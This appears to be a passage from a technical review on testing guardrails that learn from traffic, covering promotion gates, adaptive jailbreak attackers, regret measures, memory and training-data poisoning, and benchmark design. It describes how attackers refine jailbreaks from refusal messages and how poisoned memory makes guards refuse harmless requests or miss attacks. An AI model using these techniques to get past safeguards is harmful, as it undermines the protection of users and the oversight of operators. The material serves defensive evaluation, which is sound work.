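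The SAGE gate reduced this share in 19 of 20 cases across five benchmarks and four language models, and left it unchanged in the other. On mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V4, the share fell from 36.5% to 0%, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. But SAGE applies the same significance level to every edit, so it doesn't correct for repeated use of the test items. A guardrail team could combine SAGE's penalty for losses with REUSE's error budget.

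### Can the gate be less strict?

Some of REUSE's strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of gates, using a hypothetical developer who adds a meaningless tweak to each real improvement. Updates are more likely to pass when their tweak happens to suit the evaluation set. After many promotions, the developer combines the successful tweaks into an update with no real benefit. This update passes unless the gate has become stricter with each promotion. The method works like combining random guesses by majority vote, but the developer needs only the gate's decisions.

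Teams can still use the error budget more efficiently if they plan ahead. The method of Feng and colleagues transfers an approved update's share of the budget to later tests. This is safe because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error, and after a wrong approval the guarantee has already failed. At the extreme, a team that expects every update to pass can assign the whole budget to the sequence in which they all do. If the first five updates pass, the sixth then faces an ordinary 5% test and needs 113 wins out of 200 instead of 130.

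However, a single rejection under this plan leaves no error budget for further updates. SESG's first update missed the threshold on its first attempt, so a team with that record couldn't safely use this plan. Less extreme plans are more practical. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, a gate that split its error evenly over all possible histories approved two updates on average, while three methods that passed the budget on approved between 4.5 and 5.5.

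### Choosing the best of several candidates

A team may also test several versions once each and release the one with the highest score. Because of what statisticians call the winner's curse, that score will tend to be too high even if none of the versions learned from an earlier result. If ten guards each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 1,000 prompts, the highest score will average about 91.5%.

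*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. The team using it first finishes its search and fixes a shortlist of candidates. SIREN then repeatedly splits a separate set of test items in two, uses one half to assign weights to the candidates and the other half to score them, and averages the results.

Xu and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods. The winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. Much of this gap may reflect a real difference between the best candidate and the average one, rather than the winner's curse. The reference value gives higher-scoring candidates only slightly more weight, so it is close to the average of the whole shortlist, which the best candidate should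 beat even on new data.

A better comparison is with another method in the same experiment, which picked a single winner on half the items and scored it on the other half. The winner's original score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than its score under this method in all four combinations of subject and search method. Even this gap slightly overstates the bias, because choosing with half the data leads to somewhat worse choices.

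These corrections apply to the score reported for a one-time choice. They don't limit how often a series of updates makes a guardrail worse, and they become invalid if the team uses the corrected score to design the next version and then tests it on the same items. A team can use both methods by selecting a candidate on development data, using REUSE to decide whether to promote it, and measuring the released version on prompts not used in either step.

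## What do these scores say about an attacker who adapts as well?

Every guarantee so far, including the test-then-learn bound and those of the Ladder and REUSE, assumes that the test prompts come from a population that doesn't react to the guard. Adaptive data analysis lets the analyst react to earlier results, but the hidden prompts don't change. An attacker who reads each refusal before writing the next prompt breaks this assumption, so a guard can score well under all of these protocols and still fail against that attacker.

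### When the next prompt depends on the last answer

In an invented example, 1% of a very large population of jailbreak wrappers get past a fixed guard every time. The guard's ASR is therefore 1% on prompts drawn at random. An attacker with 520 prompts instead tries new wrappers until one works, then uses it for all the remaining prompts. On average, the first success takes about 100 prompts, and about 81% of the 520 prompts succeed.

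If the guard instead permanently blocks each wrapper after its first success, the attacker must search for a new one after each success, and the ASR falls back to about 1%. On random prompts the two guards get nearly the same score, because wrappers rarely repeat. A test with independent prompts can therefore miss both the main benefit of a learning guard and the main weakness of a fixed one.

A test-then-learn score still measures how the guard performed on the stream of prompts it met. But when the attacker adapts, the guard's answers help determine those prompts, so a different guard would have faced different ones.

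Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues study how much of ordinary sampling theory still holds when an adversary can adapt to the sampling in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021). In their model, an adversary submits items one at a time, a sampler decides whether to keep each one, and the adversary learns the decision before choosing the next item. An operator who reviews a random share of live traffic is in a similar position if attackers can tell which prompts the operator reviewed.

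Random sampling can fail badly here. Suppose the items are numbers, and the adversary always picks one higher than every number the sampler has kept and lower than every number it has rejected. At the end, all the kept numbers are lower than all the others, so a sampler that kept a tenth of the stream has kept exactly the lowest tenth. This attack needs very precise numbers, and with only 1,000 possible values the adversary would soon have none left between the kept and rejected numbers.

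Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of limited size can represent the stream if and only if the categories of interest form a class that is "online learnable", meaning that a learner can predict membership against an adversary with an error rate approaching that of the best rule in the class. The required sample size grows like (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε², where *d* measures the complexity of the class. If the categories are simple enough, an operator can therefore get a fair picture of hostile traffic from a random sample, though only of the traffic that this guard attracted.

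### Regret and policy regret

Theorists usually judge an online learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best single action on the same sequence of events. Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that this measure loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. Let *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the loss in round *t*, which can depend on all the learner's actions so far. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum of *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*), where each term is the loss if the learner had played a fixed action *y* in round *t* alone, after the adversary had reacted to its real earlier actions. Policy regret compares it with the sum of *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*), the total loss if the learner had played *y* from the start and the adversary had reacted to that.

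Suppose a guard blocks an attacker's first prompt and can reply with either an explanation or a fixed message. If it explains why it blocked the prompt, the attacker learns enough to succeed with 60% of the next 999 prompts, whatever the guard says from then on. If it sends the fixed message, the attacker gives up.

A guard that starts with an explanation will let about 599 attacks succeed. Its regret is zero, because switching to the fixed message in any later round would not have stopped an attack. Its policy regret is about 599, because the fixed message would have prevented the rest of the stream from arriving.

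Arora, Dekel and Tewari use an example of this kind to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the argument to games with changing states, again with an adversary whose behavior depends only on the learner's first choice.

When testers record the attacks on one guard and replay them to another, they make the same comparison as ordinary regret. If the attacker refined those attacks against the first guard, the second will probably look stronger than it would against an attacker who had refined them against it.

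The learner can do better if the adversary reacts only to the last *m* actions. It can then repeat each action for a batch of more than *m* rounds, so that only the first *m* rounds of a batch reflect earlier choices. With a fixed number of possible actions, this keeps policy regret to the order of *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero as *T* grows. A tester could similarly keep each version of a guard fixed for a batch of prompts. If the attacker reacts to the last 20 answers and each version stays for 500 prompts, at most 4% of the results reflect the previous version. That limit doesn't hold if the attacker keeps notes on every refusal.

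Low regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player whose last two actions were the same earns half a point for repeating that action and a full point for switching. If the last two actions differed, the player earns nothing. Repeating one action forever is the best policy, but its ordinary regret grows every round because switching in that round would have earned more. Any player with low regret in this game earns almost nothing. The conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own interests with learning methods that change gradually. An attacker who wants harmful answers might fit that description, but one who wants to ruin the guard's learning might not.

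### How adaptive image defenses fared

Something similar happened in image classification a few years earlier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine defenses that adjust the input image or the classifier while the classifier is in use. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after an attacker changes their pixels within a small limit. Each row below is one defense.

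| What adapts | Reported | Retested | Underlying classifier alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Input | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Model | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Input | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Input | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Input | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Input | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
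| Model | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

All nine scores fell, and four fell by more than half. The underlying classifiers in the first five rows were already robust, and the adaptive part added nothing to one and made the other four slightly worse. The last row used a smaller limit on pixel changes. Its 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of a test whose published result was 50%.

Some of the original tests were flawed. The researchers altered images to fool the underlying classifier and then passed them to the defended one. When their software failed to fool the underlying classifier, it returned the original image, so with a robust classifier, most of the supposed attacks were unaltered images.

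Croce and colleagues recommend starting with attacks prepared against the underlying model, including the unsuccessful attempts, and checking that the defense does better than that model alone. Testers should then attack the complete defense, both with full access to its workings and with access only to its outputs. If the defense makes random choices, they should average over those choices or hold them constant. They should also design attacks for this defense, which should be at least as strong as general ones. An attacker can always ignore what they know about the defense, so a weaker result means the test is flawed.

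Most of these defenses adapt to one image at a time and keep no record of earlier attacks. In this they resemble EvoDefense's retries more than a rule memory. The size of their losses doesn't predict how much a guardrail that learns would lose. But the comparison with the underlying model and the check for attacks that should be stronger but aren't both apply directly.

### Attackers that adapt to guardrails

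Language-model defenses had the same problem. In October 2025, researchers reported that most of twelve published defenses failed against attacks tailored to them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Only some tests of guards that learn use attackers that also adapt. *Rapid Response*, for example, did not adjust its altered attacks to the updated guard's answers. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) let both sides adapt. Its system, SED, starts with an empty memory and writes security rules from episodes that its own judge classifies as harmful. Two published attack programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, refine their prompts using the defended model's responses, with a fixed number of queries for each harmful request.

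On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98.0% of requests with no defense, 79.7% with the best of four other defenses and 17.8% with SED. On Kimi K3, which resists the attack better without a defense, the corresponding figures were 19.4%, 12.2% and 10.4%. SED's advantage over the other defenses therefore depends heavily on the model it protects.

Le and colleagues also measured what continued learning adds. In one stream of X-Teaming attacks on the model GLM-5.2, 23.4% of requests succeeded without a defense, 13.4% when SED's memory stopped changing after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when SED kept learning. These percentages are consistent with 75, 43 and 30 successes in 320 requests. Most of the benefit came from what SED learned in the first 100 requests. Continued learning prevented 13 more successes, but that difference could partly be chance because it compares single runs.

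An attacker can learn from every failed attempt, but SED stores nothing from the attacks it stops, so it changes little while an attacker works on one request. In a separate run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 with no defense, after a median of 3 rounds of refinement, and on 10 with SED, after a median of 11.5. Half of the ten successes against SED took at least 12 rounds, so stopping after 11 would have given an ASR of about 5% instead of 10%, and allowing more rounds might have raised it above 10%.

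*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measured the effect of extra attempts on guards with no memory. When only the attacker's first turn was scored in 21 scenarios, the ASR was 0–1%. When the attacker had 15 rounds and could read the earlier responses, it was 8.3–19.0%. The increase doesn't show how much the attacker learned from the responses, because extra attempts alone have a large effect. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Separating the effect of learning from that of extra attempts would require a control in which the attacker makes 15 attempts without seeing any responses.

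Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone. The success rate of any one attacker is therefore only a lower limit on what a better or more varied attacker could achieve, even in a larger test with the same attacker.

The guard's refusal messages can help the attacker. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that approve or reject the actions of tool-using agents. One of them, TS-Guard, explains its rejections to the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of fixed attacks, it reduced the ASR from 32.7% to 5.3%, a relative reduction of 84%. On FORK-World, where the attacker reads every message and adapts, it reduced the ASR from 95.0% to 54.6%, a relative reduction of 43%. FORK-World's attacks are also harder to stop because the attacker can alter the user's request and gets five attempts instead of one.

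Man and colleagues better isolated the effect of the messages in a second experiment, which ran an untrained guard with a fixed refusal message and then with explanations. On FORK-World, the explanations raised the ASR from 30.3% to 39.3%. On AgentDojo, where the attacker can't read them, the ASR rose only from 1.2% to 2.7%. They also tested trained guards that explained their refusals on FORK-World. The ASR was 31.1% for the guard trained against an attacker who read its messages, and 39.5% for the guard trained against one who could not. Each of these two guards was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

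When attacker and guard develop together, the ASR depends on which versions are tested against each other. Qi and colleagues found that an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against a guard from the stage when the attacker had 50. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, but newly developed attacks still got through. Man and colleagues paired every version of their attacker with every version of their guard on the training tasks, and no attacker was the strongest against all the guards. Testing a guard only against the newest attacker could therefore miss a weakness that an older one would find. If the guard trained against the attacker that tests it, the result is also weak evidence of how well it resists other attackers.

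### Attacks on the learning itself

A guard that learns from its traffic is open to a new kind of attack, in which someone influences its feedback to teach it to refuse harmless requests or let harmful ones through. Choi and colleagues tested both attacks on Membrane by adding false lessons to a clean memory at rates of 10% and 20%. One simulated attacker controlled the feedback but couldn't see inside the system, so every false lesson had to pass through the normal learning process. Another could write entries directly into the memory.

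| Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | FRR when the aim is false refusals | ASR when the aim is missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Feedback only | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Feedback only | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct writing | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct writing | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, unvetted entries given less weight | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Direct writing, unvetted entries given less weight | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

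Corrupted feedback did little damage. The guard rarely retrieved the false entries, and a filter removed at least a third of those it did retrieve. The rates are consistent with a test of 240 prompts, so the rise in ASR from 2.1% to 2.5% probably reflects one more successful prompt. At the 20% rate, false lessons meant to let attacks through also raised the FRR from 5.0% to 9.2%.

Direct writing did much more harm to ordinary users. In the worst case, nearly a third of harmless prompts were refused. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought refusals back to the clean level. In a live stream, however, every new entry starts out unvetted, so the same rule could delay protection against a real new attack.

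Choi and colleagues did not model an attacker who knows both the guard's instructions and its memory. Such an attacker could write entries that exploit the conditions for allowing a request. Choi and colleagues say this case calls for access control and monitoring in addition to the guard.

These mild results may not apply to guards that retrain. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), corrupting 1% of the training data of a continually updated jailbreak classifier caused false positive rates of up to 100% or false negative rates of up to 96%.

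Average error rates can hide damage that is limited to one topic. Suppose an attacker teaches a guard to refuse every question about one medicine, and such questions make up 1% of harmless traffic. The overall FRR rises by at most 1 percentage point, although everyone who asks about the medicine gets a refusal. A test of the learning process therefore has to score the targeted prompts separately from the rest.

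Feedback can also be wrong when nobody is attacking. In SED's tests, the judge marked some harmless tasks as harmful because they involved steps that looked harmful out of context. The resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks.

### What an evaluator has to specify

An attack success rate (ASR) against an adaptive attacker is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker and of what happens to the guard between attempts. Four recent tests differ in nearly all of these details.

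| Test | What the attacker sees | Attempts | Does the guard learn during the test? | When does its state reset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, live streams | Nothing from the guard; attacks prepared in advance | One prompt per request | Yes, after each decision | Before each stream |
| Jain and colleagues | The defender's earlier responses | 15 rounds | No | After every response |
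| Le and colleagues, SED | The defended model's responses | A fixed query budget per request | Yes, from episodes its judge calls harmful | Before each benchmark |
| Man and colleagues, FORK-World | Actions, their results and the guard's messages | Five per scenario, adapting within each | No | Rules stay fixed; record of decisions covers one attempt |

An evaluator should say whether the attacker can see more than the guard's answers, such as its instructions, stored rules or weights, and whether the attacker can practice on a private copy. Such practice matters particularly when the guard learns, because the deployed version can't learn from failed attempts against the copy. Man and colleagues note that an attacker who prepares offline against their frozen guard might find failures that their test missed.

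The number of attempts has to be reported with a rule for counting successes. If an attacker's first 14 prompts for a request fail and the 15th succeeds, the ASR is 7% per prompt and 100% per request. The per-prompt figure describes the guard's workload, but someone worried about a single dangerous answer needs the per-request figure.

When the guard can learn also matters. A guard that updates after every prompt can respond during an attack, but one that updates overnight is effectively frozen against an attacker who finishes in an hour. Testing the overnight guard with immediate updates would make it look safer than it is. The evaluator should also report where the guard's feedback comes from and whether the attacker can influence it.

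Finally, the test needs a rule for when each side's memory is reset. If the guard keeps its memory between requests, what it learns from early attacks can help it block later ones, so the results for 320 requests are not 320 independent trials. Repeating the whole stream from the same starting state shows how much the outcome varies. If the guard resets before every request but the attacker keeps its notes, the attacker has an advantage it wouldn't have against a guard that remembers. If only the attacker resets, the guard has the advantage, and the score measures how it handles a series of new attackers rather than a persistent one.

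## How should an adaptive defense and its benchmark be designed for a sound test?

A sound test starts from a claim about particular attacks. The tester then keeps some of those attacks away from everything that learns, including the guard, its developers and any software that tunes it. In order, the steps are:

1. State the claim.
2. Divide the prompts by attack family and by date, not at random.
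3. Assign different families to learning, tuning and the final test.
4. Run the learning stream in several orders.
5. At fixed points in the stream, test a read-only copy of the guard on the same set of probe prompts.
6. Pair attacks with harmless requests that resemble them.
7. Use different judges for the guard's feedback and for its scores.
8. Run the same guard with learning switched off, as a control.
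9. Open the final set once, or only through a promotion gate such as REUSE.

Most of these steps cost little. The expensive part is finding enough attack families.

### The claim decides the test

The test attacks should match the claim made about the guard. A claim that the guard blocks 95% of further examples of an attack after seeing 50 is about known families, so it should be tested with new payloads in familiar wrappers. A claim that the guard will block 95% of next quarter's attacks should be tested with attacks that appeared after its last update, in the mix of old and new families that the operator expects. A claim about unfamiliar attacks should be tested with families withheld from the guard. All three claims should specify an acceptable false refusal rate (FRR) and what the attacker can see and do.

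*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling plan and decision rule in advance. Otherwise a team that set out to test unfamiliar attacks can present a good score on familiar ones as its main result.

A general claim about a defense also requires testing it against more than one kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses against a genetic search, which breeds prompts from earlier ones, and against an attack driven by a language model. The genetic search succeeded 3% of the time against a guard model and 75% against a prompt that encouraged refusals. The language-model attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model and 7% against the prompt, so which of these two defenses was better depended on the attack.

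### Splitting by family and by date

A random split puts prompts from the same source in both the training and test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how this affects classifiers that flag malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using prompts from 18 public datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when prompts from every dataset appeared in both training and test data, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

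One reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. This is only part of the explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

The harmless prompts need withheld sources too. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false alarms, so withholding a family doesn't always lower the score. But all four families were ways to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The result is little evidence of how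 the detector would handle other kinds of attacks or harmless traffic.

Withholding each attack family in turn makes good use of a small collection, but it requires one full learning run per family. Closely related attacks such as PAIR and TAP should be withheld together. Each family also needs many different payloads. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the released prompts for one attack all made the same harmful request, so a guard could have blocked the whole family by recognizing its topic. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests.

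*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes another error, temporal bias, which occurs when the training data include samples from after the test samples. To prevent it when testing a guardrail, evaluators need to know the latest date on which any part of the guardrail could have learned from an attack. This depends on both the dates of the underlying model's training data and the day the designers last changed the instructions.

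### JailbreaksOverTime, a test in order of date

Piet and colleagues released *JailbreaksOverTime* in April 2025. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived snapshots of its data and extracted 76 exploits that work with any harmful question. Each exploit enters the record on the day its net votes peaked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws favored the exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. The rest favored exploits that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate users who follow trends.

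This produced 3,000 prompts. About 900 more came from JailbreakHub, a collection from online forums and similar sites, which the researchers had to filter and relabel. They added a different harmful question to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing questions. The harmless prompts are real chatbot requests from WildChat, from the same months.

The detector is a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers first train it on human labels from an initial period. They then use test-then-learn in batches. The detector classifies each new batch of prompts, and the researchers retrain it on all the data so far, using its own classifications as labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught when 0.3% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm.

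| Initial human labels | Retraining | Own verdicts as labels | Human labels throughout | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| One week | Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector with a month of initial labels caught 99.7% with either kind of label and 95.8% without retraining. A test should use the same feedback that the guard will get when deployed. In the table, the detector with one week of initial labels and infrequent updates gained almost nothing from retraining on its own verdicts, which a test that supplied human labels would have missed.

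Ordering the prompts by date keeps later attacks out of the retraining data, but it doesn't make those attacks new. The 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts average 39 per exploit, so after the first months most of them probably put a new question into an exploit the detector had already been trained on. The 99.7% result is good evidence about recurring exploits.

Piet and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks from two automated methods that aren't in the record, GCG and AutoDAN. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN. These prompts contained harmful questions too, so the detector had probably learned to recognize the wording of human-written exploits more than harm itself.

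A second system did better, catching 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, swaps in ten other harmful questions, and flags the prompt if the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm. On the main record, though, it was less accurate than the detector.

GCG is an extreme case because its prompts include machine-made strings that look nothing like a role-play script. The detection rate for each of the 76 exploits during its first week in the record would be more useful. This is easy to calculate from the benchmark's dates, but the published rates are averages over longer periods.

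Three other features probably favor the detector. Llama-3.2 came out in 2024, after every attack in the record, so its training data may have included some of them. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from different websites than the harmless prompts, so the detector can use the shortcut that Fomin found. Dating an exploit from its peak in votes leaves out the earlier period when only a few people were using it.

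### How many families a test needs

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common safety test sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. Even if the prompts are independent, 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate.

Prompts from one family aren't independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With *m* prompts per family, it is

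1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the within-family correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between families. If every family has the same attack success rate (ASR), ρ is 0. If each family either always succeeds or always fails, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

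Suppose a test has ten families of 50 prompts each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The table compares other ways to build a test and gives the standard error of each for an ASR of 20%.

| Families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 | 9.4 points |
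| 10 | 50 | 500 | 20 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 38 | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 | 3.1 points |

Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts in the same ten families barely reduces the standard error, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 20 here. Spreading 500 prompts over 50 families cuts the standard error by more than half. This assumes that the families are a fair sample of the attacks the claim covers.

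The value of ρ varies widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, measured a ρ of about 0.9 among questions built from the same rule. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured 0.171 among responses to the same prompt, so its 8,830 responses had an effective sample size of 1,716.

For guardrails, we can roughly estimate ρ from the six withheld attacks that Choi and colleagues ran against Membrane on HarmBench. The ASRs ranged from 13.4% to 46.6%, which implies a ρ of about 0.1. Even this low value matters with 320 prompts per attack. The 95% interval around the mean ASR of 23.5% is 21.6% to 25.4% if we treat all 1,920 prompts as independent, but widens to 9.5% to 37.5% if we treat the six attacks as the sample.

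The choice of method for calculating the interval matters when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on small tests with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. Kaur recommends modeling the grouping and warns against putting the effective sample size into the standard exact formula for proportions, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

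A perfect score needs particular caution. If each family either succeeds entirely or fails entirely, and a defense blocks all ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of families that would succeed is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires testing 59 families and blocking them all.

### Separate sets, several orders

The final test should get a large share of the families, because the number of families limits its precision. With 60 families, a team might use 20 for learning, 10 for tuning and 30 for the final test. At ten prompts per family and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 prompts in the final set would give about as much precision as 55 independent prompts. No harmful request should appear in more than one set, even in a different wrapper.

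The learning stream has to show what happens when an unfamiliar attack arrives. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) does this with streams of 40 prompts from one known source followed by 40 from another, which is either known or withheld. The switches between known sources act as a control, because they show how much results change from switching sources alone.

A test shouldn't simply present prompts in the order of the benchmark's file. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system called ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks. In the default order, which ran from easy tasks to hard ones, it raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points, but in shuffled orders it lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

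Ye and colleagues also repeated runs in the same order. Adding a learning memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early chance events changed what the agent stored. A tester should therefore run each order at least two or three times. If the claim is about future attacks, the main run should present attacks in date order. The other runs can change the order in which attack families first appear, but should keep each burst of similar attacks together, since a full shuffle would remove the bursts that occur in deployment.

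### Checkpoints and controls

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran checkpoint tests on trading agents that learn from experience. They froze a copy of each agent before learning and after each of five updates, then tested the copies on market episodes the agents never learned from.

The evaluation used two controls: an agent that went through the same stream without learning, and the trained agent with access to its stored lessons switched off. A method called SkillBoost scored 1.60 above the non-learning agent on episodes similar to those it had learned from and 0.54 above it when the conditions changed. Its score fell by 1.24 without its stored lessons, so much of its performance depended on them. Another method, SkillOpt, scored 0.76 above the non-learning agent on similar episodes but 0.27 below it under changed conditions, and switching off its lessons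 made almost no difference.

Both controls are useful for guardrails. A memory guard often has other components, such as a model call that classifies each prompt, and these can block attacks even when the memory is empty. Running the guard with learning switched off measures how much they block on their own. The tester should compare the guard's ASR with learning on and off, at equal FRRs.

The averages in Lin and colleagues' study hid some severe losses. SkillOpt got worse on an earlier skill in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the non-learning agent, whose results also varied by chance. But SkillOpt's average loss in the worst tenth of cases was 12.7, compared with 7.5 for the non-learning agent. Checkpoint results for a guardrail should therefore include the result for the worst family as well as the mean.

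Developers will change the guard in response to these results, so the probe prompts should come from the learning and tuning families, and none from the final families.

### Harmless requests and judges

Pairing each attack with a similar harmless request shows whether a guard recognizes harm or only an unusual format. Choi and colleagues found that, among the harmless requests in AgentHarm's pairs, Membrane refused 7–14%, earlier memory-based guards 28–53%, and fixed guards up to 85%. A sample of ordinary traffic is also needed to show how many refusals typical users would see. As Beyer and colleagues point out, testing for false refusals takes only one response per prompt, so even a small team can run a large set.

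The guard shouldn't receive the harmless partner as a labeled lesson during the stream unless it would also have one after release.

Judges make two kinds of error, and their effect depends on the true ASR. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, gives the formula

expected measured ASR = *h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the true ASR, *h* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose *h* is 90% and *f* is 5%. A guard with a true ASR of 10% will measure 13.5%, and one with a true ASR of 1% will measure 5.9%. A tenfold improvement looks like a little more than a twofold one.

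A tester who knows *h* and *f* can solve the formula for *a*. Because *h* and *f* can differ between attacks, estimating them requires people to label a random sample of answers from each attack family. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels and found that JADES did best overall and that HarmBench and StrongReject also did well.

If one judge teaches the guard and a different judge scores it, their mistakes won't automatically coincide. Some attack programs also use a judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack tuned on a judge's verdicts may find prompts that fool the judge without producing real harm. A test with such an attacker therefore needs a third judge for scoring, separate from those used by the guard and the attacker.

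### Rules for benchmark builders

A public benchmark soon stops measuring how well guards handle new attack families, because developers will add its attacks to their guards. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, divides its 1,670 items into a public validation set of 498, a private test set of 500, and a reserve of 672 that replaces the test set if it leaks. For guardrails, the reserve has to consist of different attack families from the test set, since one leaked prompt can reveal a whole template.

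*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes retiring a fixed share of the items after every round. The organizers may publish retired items, but those items never count toward a new score. If a benchmark has 50 private families and a fifth are retired each round, the builder needs ten new families per round.

Replacing items also changes the benchmark's difficulty. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends rerunning an unchanged set to measure progress, testing a newer set alongside it, and reporting the results separately. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) freezes each release, including the assignment of items to families. Fixed assignments matter for new-family scores because regrouping the attacks can turn a known family into a new one.

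Every item needs a record of when someone first used the attack, when it became public and when it entered the benchmark. A tester who has only the last date can't tell whether the attack was new to the guard.

The organizer should test a copy of the guard on the benchmark's own system, then delete the copy and any test prompts it stored. If the developer will offer the guard only as an online service, the developer's servers receive the full text of the attacks, and those attack families are no longer private.

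Developers should get only the feedback their decision requires, often just pass or fail. Detailed results by family can come from retired items. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) recommends logging access to test items. For an adaptive guard, the log should record each version tested, the date and exactly what the developer learned.

### What this costs

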